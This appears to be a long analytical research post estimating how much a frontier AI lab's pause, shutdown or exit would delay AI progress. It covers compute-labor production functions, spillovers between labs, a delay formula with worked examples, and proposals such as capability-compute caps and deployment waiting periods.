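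The gap is larger when estimated from 2025 cloud bills. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion, which implies that Anthropic spent about $6.4 billion. If research again accounts for 75% of Anthropic's spending and 50% of OpenAI's, Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on research, or 60% of OpenAI's $8 billion. The two estimates may differ partly because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

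By the formula above, a lab with 60% of a rival's research compute would be less than three months behind. Anthropic could have made up the difference with methods 1.7 times as efficient, which is within the roughly twofold range that Mertens and colleagues found among the leading companies. So its rise probably depended on better methods or better choices about what to work on, but the compute shortage it had to overcome was far smaller than tenfold.

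Anthropic's compute spending also rose with its revenue, roughly doubling in the spring of 2026 from about $3 billion a quarter to $5.6 billion. If Anthropic spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year would be about $28 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion.

Part of Anthropic's lead may also come from trouble at OpenAI. Parrack says failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. When two labs are this close, a delay of that length can decide which one is ahead. The index also ranks only models that companies have made available for testing, and either lab may have a better one it hasn't released.

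### Why chips and ideas are hard to separate

Chips, talent and revenue each help a lab get the others. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, and Zuckerberg offered them compute as well as money. Good researchers make better models, which bring in customers and money for more chips. Suppose a lab has one very good idea, sells the resulting model, and spends the proceeds on data centers. A year later it has an excellent model and many chips, and a table like the one above would make it look as if the chips came first.

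The labs with fewer chips in this comparison are unusually successful. Many companies with few chips never make a model that outsiders notice, so Moonshot shows what is possible with limited compute, which may be far better than what is typical.

A cleaner test would change only a lab's chips. If Moonshot lost its overseas computing, that would come close, though the United States is also trying to restrict distillation at the same time. SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 was another partial test, but the expansion of Colossus II confounds it.

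The evidence best fits the view that a lab needs a great deal of compute to lead, but also needs something else. No lab known to have only a tenth of the leaders' compute led the index in late 2026, and neither did Meta or SpaceXAI, which had far more than a tenth. The effect of a withdrawal would therefore depend on which rival got the chips. OpenAI and Google have shown that they can turn more compute into leading models. Meta and SpaceXAI have a weaker record, so the same chips might add less there. Moonshot might gain the most from each additional chip, but American export rules make it one of the labs least likely to get more.

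## How research output depends on chips and people together

Comparing labs doesn't tell us how much more research a rival would do with a departing lab's chips but none of its staff. Economists handle this kind of question with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of inputs. For the number of chips an Anthropic shutdown would free, the formula gives a modest speedup unless the rival is badly short of either chips or people.

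### A formula for two inputs

Careful planning can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Chips can also partly make up for a shortage of people, because a team with plenty of chips can test every option instead of spending a week deciding which to try.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily a lab can substitute chips for researchers, or the reverse. Suppose salaries double while the price of compute stays the same, and a lab wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible. If it then uses twice as many chips per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses four times as many, σ is 2. If it barely changes the mix, because each researcher needs a certain number of chips, σ is near zero. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

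The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

research output = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the lab's research chips and L is its research labor, both measured relative to today's levels, so each starts at 1. The share a measures how much output currently depends on chips, and at 0.5 chips and labor matter equally. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

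If a rival gains 50% more chips but no more staff, its output rises by about 22% with equal shares and σ at 1, because 1.5^0.5 is 1.22. With σ near zero, output rises by up to 50% if chips were scarce and not at all if people were. The table also shows the effect of having ten times the chips, with equal shares in the last three rows.

| σ | Output with 50% more chips | Output with ten times the chips |
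|---|---|---|
| Near 0, people scarce | No change | No change |
| Near 0, chips scarce | Up to 50% more | Up to 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 20% more | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 22% more | 3.2 times as much |
| 2.6 | 24% more | 4.6 times as much |

For a 50% gain in research compute, it hardly matters whether σ is 0.5 or 2.6. The first few extra chips add the same output in either case, and σ only determines how quickly the benefit of each additional chip falls. A withdrawal would probably give rivals a smaller gain than that. If the four other large labs got the half of Anthropic's compute that is used for research, their research compute would grow by 24%, and their output would rise by 11% or 12% at any of those values of σ.

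The share a makes more difference. If a lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs at competitive prices, it spends on each input in proportion to that input's share in the formula. On that basis, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the chips' share at OpenAI is about 0.67, with a range of 0.59 to 0.75. With σ at 1, 50% more chips would then raise output by 31% instead of 22%. The estimated share could be too high if labs can rent chips more easily than they can find good researchers, because they would then spend more on chips than the chips' usefulness alone would justify.

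### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Eleven cover DeepMind and only a few cover DeepSeek.

For each observation they needed the number of staff, the average wage, the amount of research compute and its price. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and they filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute using GPU rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each lab was probably using. They then looked at how compute per employee changed within each company as wages rose relative to the price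 of compute.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if wages double relative to compute prices, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee, so chips and labor are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which experiments have to grow along with frontier models. This version uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. If research compute is a third of training compute, and an experiment at one-thousandth of full scale is large enough to be informative, the lab can run about 333 of them. Doubling both research and training compute leaves that number unchanged. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate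 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labor nearly perfect complements.

The result reverses because the price of the input moves in the opposite direction. If the price of a unit of compute falls by 90%, wages stay level, and the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of a frontier training run costs ten times as much. Labs devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute over this period. If compute was getting cheaper, they must have bought enough extra compute to replace some labor, but if experiments were getting more expensive, labs spent more on them because labor couldn't replace them.

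The data are weakest on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research to training compute, one to three for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its research budget that year, so the true ratio may have been closer to nine to one. This error doesn't matter if the ratio was equally wrong for every company and year. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong". They also had to count all staff as researchers and couldn't account for differences in skill.

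The baseline estimate is less certain than its small standard error suggests. Using only data since 2020 lowers σ to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, they got 0.89, which would make chips and labor mild complements even in the baseline version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both worked on, calls the findings inconclusive.

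*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives a reason to doubt the version with near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is little sign that it did. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. Economists found a lower value, 0.7, for labor and machinery in American factories, where companies can't test a new plant at one-thousandth of its size.

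On the other side, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past discoveries that found the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that pattern holds, small experiments would be enough for many modest improvements but not for an advance as large as the Transformer. My guess is that σ is somewhat below 1 for most research and much lower for the few ideas that only work at scale.

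If the near-frontier version is right, the effect of extra chips depends on how a rival uses them. A rival that puts 50% more compute into both experiments and training gets a better model from the larger training run, but it can't run more near-frontier experiments, so its research goes no faster. If it keeps its training runs the same size, it can run more experiments, but they help only if it has people to plan and interpret them.

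Labs could themselves settle much of the uncertainty about how research output depends on compute and researchers. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

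### Duplicated work

Doubling a field's research effort usually less than doubles its progress, partly because teams repeat one another's work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is one of several economists who handle this with an exponent, λ:

pace of progress is proportional to (total research effort)^λ

If λ is 1, no effort goes to waste, and a field that loses 20% of its effort slows by 20%. If λ is 0.5, pace varies with the square root of effort, and the same loss slows the field by about 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. The 0.5 is only an illustration; Whitfill and Wu left estimating λ for future work.

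A small example shows where a number like 11% could come from. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth testing, and five labs each pick 20 at random without telling the others. Together they test about 67 different ideas, because many are tested more than once. If one lab closes and its chips sit idle, the other four test about 59, or 12% fewer. If the four also take over its chips and have enough staff to use them, each tests 25, and together they test about 68.

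So concentrating the same chips in four labs instead of five makes up for the lost lab, but the labs test only about 2% more distinct ideas because they repeat less work. The gain would be much larger if one lab had all the chips and kept good records, since it could test all 100 ideas. Real labs don't choose at random, and they probably overlap most on the ideas that look best. In that case, closing one lab would mean losing even fewer ideas, although one of them might be important.

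Concentration also allows larger runs. If OpenAI bought Anthropic, it could run a test about 68% larger than before. That would be decisive only for an idea that needed slightly more compute than OpenAI already had. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew over many orders of magnitude of compute, and a 68% increase covers very little of that range.

Finishing experiments sooner is probably more useful. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named experiment runtime as the main constraint on how far advanced AI could speed up their field. With 68% more chips, a 30-day experiment could take 18 days if the work divided perfectly among them. Work rarely divides that well, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others however many chips are free.

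A lab that suddenly becomes much larger also has to organize the extra work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the means to divide it, coordinate it and combine the results. Teams of AI agents that share a project are one such means. A lab without good means of organizing the work might absorb a competitor's chips and staff but produce little extra research in the first few months.

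### When compute grows more slowly

So far this section has considered only a one-time change in the rival's chips. A withdrawal could also slow the growth of compute, for example if lenders became more cautious or suppliers canceled data centers meant for the departing lab. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effects of slower compute growth.

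The researchers measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and experiment compute is the only input that improves the algorithms. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a lab with a fixed number of chips progresses more and more slowly, and steady progress requires steady growth in chips. Algorithms therefore eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If compute growth halves, measured on a logarithmic scale, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

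If a withdrawal reduced the growth of the remaining labs' compute from fourfold to threefold a year, their capability would grow about 21% more slowly, since the logarithm of 3 is 79% of the logarithm of 4. Each year they would fall further behind where they would otherwise have been. If they instead had a one-time loss of a fifth of their compute, and it then grew as fast as before, progress would slow at first but return to its old rate, probably within months. They would still be behind, but the gap would stop growing.

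This result depends on leaving staff out of the model. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which algorithms improve with both compute and staff, with σ set to 1. In that version, halving compute growth while staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. They gave staff a weight of 0.67, whereas Ho and Whitfill give that weight to compute. Swapping the weights would bring the reduction slightly closer to 50%.

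They also tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, and their time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. However, the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families is a small sample.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, models are forecast to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. Requiring 80% reliability lengthens the delay from four years to seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown.

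Newer data cast some doubt on the model. According to METR figures that Tadepalli cites, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019 to 2025. If compute growth didn't speed up by the same proportion, something other than chips contributed, possibly research done by AI.

### When chips do the research

A lab can use its chips to run AI agents that write code, plan experiments and analyze the results. These agents do the work of researchers, so some of the lab's chips now count as labor in the production function. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, which was presumably tiny.

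This raises what a rival gains from extra chips. Suppose again that it gets 50% more chips and no new staff, with σ at 1 and equal shares for experiments and labor. If people do all the labor, output rises by 22%. If AI agents do half of it, output rises by 36%, because the extra chips add to both experiments and labor (1.5^0.75). If agents could do all of it, output would rise by 50% whatever σ was, since the rival would have 50% more of both.

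In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and the ones only people can do limit total output. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so having plenty of code doesn't make up for having nobody to choose the experiments. If AI could do half the tasks and had unlimited chips to run on, research output would be about six times what people could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, output would be more than 360 times as high as people could produce alone. The limit set by the remaining human work therefore rises very quickly as AI takes over more tasks.

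A lab has a limited number of chips, so using them for more kinds of task leaves fewer for each. Tadepalli calculates whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no new chips or staff. For that to happen, both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip would have to grow fast enough. Work per chip grew more slowly than the share of tasks in 80% of simulations, and both grew fast enough in 49%. This suggests that a lab is more likely to run short of AI labor, which takes chips, than to get stuck on tasks that only people can do. But Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the model can't show whether experiments would hold research back sooner.

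Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index of capabilities to estimate how much AI must speed up research for progress to sustain itself without more chips or people. In their calibration, raising research effort by some percentage eventually improves algorithms by about the same percentage, and a 15% improvement in algorithms adds about one point to a model's score. Progress could therefore sustain itself if each added point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI made them four times as productive, which the company doubts, research effort would have risen by only about 9% per point. The gain per point seems to be rising, but on these figures labs still needed more chips in 2026 to keep up their pace.

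A shortage of experiments could limit research progress even if AI did all the labor. Forethought calculates how fast progress could get with unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips. If chips and labor have equal shares, the limit is about 32 times today's pace when σ is 0.83, but only about 6 times when σ is 0.7. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times implausible, because so many researchers could improve every part of the system and stop unpromising experiments early. If σ is 1, there is no fixed limit, but Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding chips constant would still cut the return on extra research labor to about a third.

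Automation therefore makes a departing lab's chips more valuable to rivals and most of its staff less valuable. A rival short of engineers can use chips to run more agents, and if it has more good proposals than it can test, it can move the same chips to experiments the next day. It can't yet turn chips into good research judgment. If its agents could prepare 1,000 experiments a week and its chips could run only 50, it would gain most from the people best at choosing those 50, who might be a handful of senior staff from the lab that closed.

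## Calculating the delay from a withdrawal

The delay from a withdrawal depends on how far behind the next lab is, how soon it can use the freed chips, how much those chips speed it up, and how much it had been learning from the lab that left. A short formula converts these into months. Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so the formula is better for seeing which ones matter than for predicting a date.

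### The formula

Choose a capability that the leading lab would reach in M months if it carried on, such as completing software projects that take a person a month. The other inputs are:

- L, the lead: how many months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level
- T, the months until the rival's research benefits from the freed chips
- s, the rival's gain in research compute as a fraction of what it would have had anyway, so 0.5 means 50% more
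- e, the response of its pace to extra chips: with a gain of s, its pace is multiplied by (1 + s)^e
- k, the share of its pace that came from the leader's spillovers

One month of progress is what the rival would achieve in a month if the leader stayed. The rival needs L months of progress to reach the leader's present level and another M months to reach the chosen capability. Once the leader stops, the rival loses the spillovers, so its pace falls from 1 to 1 − k. By month T it has made (1 − k) × T months of progress. The chips then raise its pace to (1 − k)(1 + s)^e, and dividing the remaining progress by that pace gives the rest of the time:

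arrival = T + [(M + L) ÷ (1 − k) − T] ÷ (1 + s)^e

delay = arrival − M

If (M + L) ÷ (1 − k) is less than T, the rival arrives before the chips can help, and its arrival time is (M + L) ÷ (1 − k).

### A worked example

Suppose the leader is 12 months from the capability and 3 months ahead of the rival. Suppose also that its chips pass to the rival after 4 months and increase the rival's research compute by 50%, and that e is 0.4. The 50% gain is larger than the 24% that the other four large labs would share after an Anthropic shutdown, but smaller than the 68% OpenAI would gain by buying the company.

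With k at 0.1, the rival makes 3.6 months of progress in the first four months and has 11.4 left. Its pace then rises to 0.9 × 1.5^0.4, or about 1.06, so the rest takes 10.8 months. It arrives after 14.8 months, 2.8 months later than the leader would have.

| Share of pace lost with the leader (k) | Delay if the chips pass | Delay if no chips pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 0.1 | 2.8 months | 4.7 months |
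| 0.2 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |

The next table starts from the 2.8-month result and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value and delay | High value and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, L | 0 months: −0.1 | 6 months: 5.6 |
| Time until chips pass, T | 2 months: 2.5 | 12 months: 4.0 |
| Gain in chips, s | 0.1: 4.2 | 1.0: 1.6 |
| Response to chips, e | 0.2: 3.7 | 0.7: 1.5 |
| Lost spillovers, k | 0: 1.4 | 0.2: 4.5 |
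| Time to the capability, M | 6 months: 3.1 | 24 months: 2.1 |

A negative delay means the rival arrives before the leader would have. Over these ranges, the lead affects the delay most, followed by the spillovers. The handover date matters less, because waiting a few months only postpones a modest speedup.

### Three kinds of exit

OpenAI was close behind Anthropic in late 2026, and CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month, so a reasonable range for L is 0 to 3 months. The rental of Colossus suggests that chips could change hands in about 2 months, but a slow bankruptcy could make T longer than a year. The gain s is about 0.24 if half of Anthropic's chips go to the other labs' research, and 0.36 if three-quarters do.

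*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If the staff stay the same, the exponent e is 0.45. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the chips' share would make it 0.67, and it would be closer to zero for a rival short of people. These exponents describe research output, but models also improve because training runs get bigger, so applying them to the overall pace of improvement is a further assumption.

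The value of k is easy to overstate because new discoveries are only part of progress. In the earlier example of four equal labs, when one closed, the others lost between a twelfth and a quarter of new discoveries. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, methods account for about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Taking a twelfth to a quarter of that puts k between about 3.5% and 10%. A guess in Epoch AI's newsletter that methods improve tenfold a year would raise the upper figure to 16%.

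The table uses 12 months for M throughout. The "short" and "long" cases each combine inputs that all push the delay in the same direction, so the actual delay probably falls between them.

| Case | L | T | s | e | k | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, short | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Training pause, middle | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| Training pause, long | 3 | – | 0 | – | 0.15 | 5.6 |
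| Full shutdown, short | 0 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.03 | −1.6 |
| Full shutdown, middle | 1 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Full shutdown, long | 3 | 15 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| Exit of a lab that doesn't lead, short | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Exit of a lab that doesn't lead, middle | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| Exit of a lab that doesn't lead, long | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0.05 | 0.6 |

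In the middle rows, a pause delays the frontier about twice as long as a shutdown, because rivals then get neither the lab's chips nor its staff. Without those staff, more of the lab's planned research goes undone, so k is higher. The pause rows assume that the lab stops both training runs and capabilities research, the wider of the two scopes Irving allows, and that it doesn't resume before a rival arrives.

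When a lab that doesn't lead closes, the leader has no gap to make up, so L is zero. The leader loses whatever it was learning from the other lab and may gain some of its chips. The value of 0.2 for s is roughly what the other large labs would gain if they got half of Meta's chips, though Meta might prefer to use them for advertising. The closure of a lab like DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, could slow the leaders more than the lab's size suggests.

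A short pause needs another step in the calculation, because the paused lab may still finish before its rival. The frontier's delay is then the shorter of the lab's own delay and the one the formula gives for its rival. For example, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. The model will be at least six weeks late, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). If OpenAI is a month behind, a six-week delay at Anthropic holds back the frontier by only about a month.

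Anthropic may not lose the full six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that no model uses yet. When training resumes, the lab can apply them all at once. Lifland adds that the methods could spread to other companies or be stolen by China in the meantime.

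### When lost knowledge outweighs missing chips

In the worked example, missing out on the chips costs the rival about 1.6 months, the difference between 3.0 and 1.4. Losing the leader's discoveries costs the same amount when k is about 0.11. Above that, the frontier is delayed by more than the original lead even though the rival gets the chips. The general threshold is:

k = 1 − (M + L) ÷ [T + (M + L − T) × (1 + s)^e]

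With the middle inputs for a full shutdown, the threshold is 6%, because each rival gets a smaller gain in chips. If OpenAI bought Anthropic and could use its chips after six months, the threshold would be about 12%, assuming e is 0.45 and the lead is one month. If the chips can't help before the milestone, or the rival has nobody to run more experiments, the threshold is zero and any lost knowledge matters more than the chips.

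The estimates of k range from about 3% to 16%, on both sides of the shutdown threshold. Whether chips or knowledge matters more therefore depends mostly on how many of the departing lab's discoveries its rivals would have made themselves.

### How the calculation goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to count capacity that nobody has built yet. Suppose the departing lab's working chips would give a rival 50% more compute, and its contracts for 2028 would add another 100%. Putting the whole 150% into the worked example at month 4, with k at zero, makes the rival arrive slightly earlier than the leader would have. But chips that start work in 2028 can't help a rival reach a capability due in late 2027, so the delay is still 1.4 months. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year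 between starting a project and using it. The gap between signed and working capacity may therefore grow.

It is also easy to count chips twice when the departing lab rents them from a rival. Suppose a cloud company owns 300 chips, uses 200 for its own models and rents 100 to the departing lab. Taking back the 100 chips increases its research compute from 200 to 300, a gain of 50%. Adding them to the 300 it owns would wrongly give a total of 400. In the published estimates, SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 include Colossus 1, which Anthropic has rented since May. Adding that figure to a late-2026 estimate for Anthropic would count about 300,000 H100-equivalents twice.

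The delay equals the lead only if the rival gains no chips and loses no spillovers, or if the two effects cancel. In the worked example, a three-month lead produces delays ranging from 1.4 to 6.8 months. A departing lab with no lead can still cause a three-month delay if the rival gets none of its chips and k is 0.2.

The formula assumes that the rival's pace changes only twice, when the leader stops and when the chips arrive. But a fixed number of chips helps less as the rival's own compute grows. If that compute quadruples in a year, chips that would add 50% to it today would add only 12.5% by then. Allowing for this in the worked example raises the delay from 1.4 to about 2.3 months when k is zero.

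Even if the extra chips grew along with the rest, their benefit would be limited. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, a lab whose compute is always 50% larger follows the path it would have followed anyway, only earlier. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes 3.5 months to grow by 50%, so the chips can bring the rival's arrival forward by at most 3.5 months. The formula has no such limit and gives a benefit of more than 3.5 months once M exceeds about two years, so it shouldn't be used for distant milestones.

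The pace of the whole field is also changing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A milestone 12 months away at today's pace would then arrive sooner.

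How much acceleration shortens the delay depends on its cause. Suppose every lab's pace doubles over the next year because chips become more plentiful. A rival three months behind today can close the gap faster later, so the delay is only about 1.4 months even if it gets none of the leader's chips. If the acceleration comes instead from each lab's own models doing research, the rival speeds up only as its models improve, and it stays three months behind. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra R&D compute Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy.

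### A cap on every company

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a different way of slowing down. AI companies would use no more than a fixed share of their compute for capabilities, and independent auditors would check how they use the rest. Capabilities compute includes experiments, data generation, training, and the AI agents that help with all three. Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

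A simple calculation gives a similar number. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, and a 15% cap cuts that compute to 23% of what it was (15 ÷ 64). With e at 0.45, the company's pace falls to about 52% of its earlier rate, so a capability that was 12 months away takes 23, a delay of 11 months. A company that started with 50% in capabilities research would be delayed by about nine months. As another check, if a company's total compute quadruples every year, a cut to 23% returns its capabilities compute to about its level a year earlier. Capabilities compute keeps growing after the initial cut because the cap is a share of a growing total.

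If only the leader adopts the cap, it still takes 23 months, but an uncapped rival three months behind arrives in month 15, so the frontier moves back by only three months. When every company slows down together, no rival is ready to take the leader's place, and the spare chips go to customers and safety research instead of to a competitor's experiments. A cap that leaves every lab in business can therefore cause a much longer delay than closing one of them.

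Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, but Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. That analysis considers limits on the size of a single project. A 15% cap would apply to all of a company's capabilities work combined, so it would reduce the number of small experiments as well as large ones.

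The length of the delay also depends on which activity the companies restrict. Amodei has proposed that they wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a waiting period with a cap on R&D compute, because the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

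A cap on American companies alone would leave rivals in China uncapped. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind and gets a fifth of its pace from American discoveries. If the cap halves the flow of those discoveries, the Chinese lab loses a tenth of its pace and arrives in month 20, before the capped American labs in month 23. The cap would then delay the frontier by eight months, not eleven. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack thinks the United States has a large enough advantage in compute to slow down. If a Chinese lab did get close, American companies could move some of their chips back to capabilities research.
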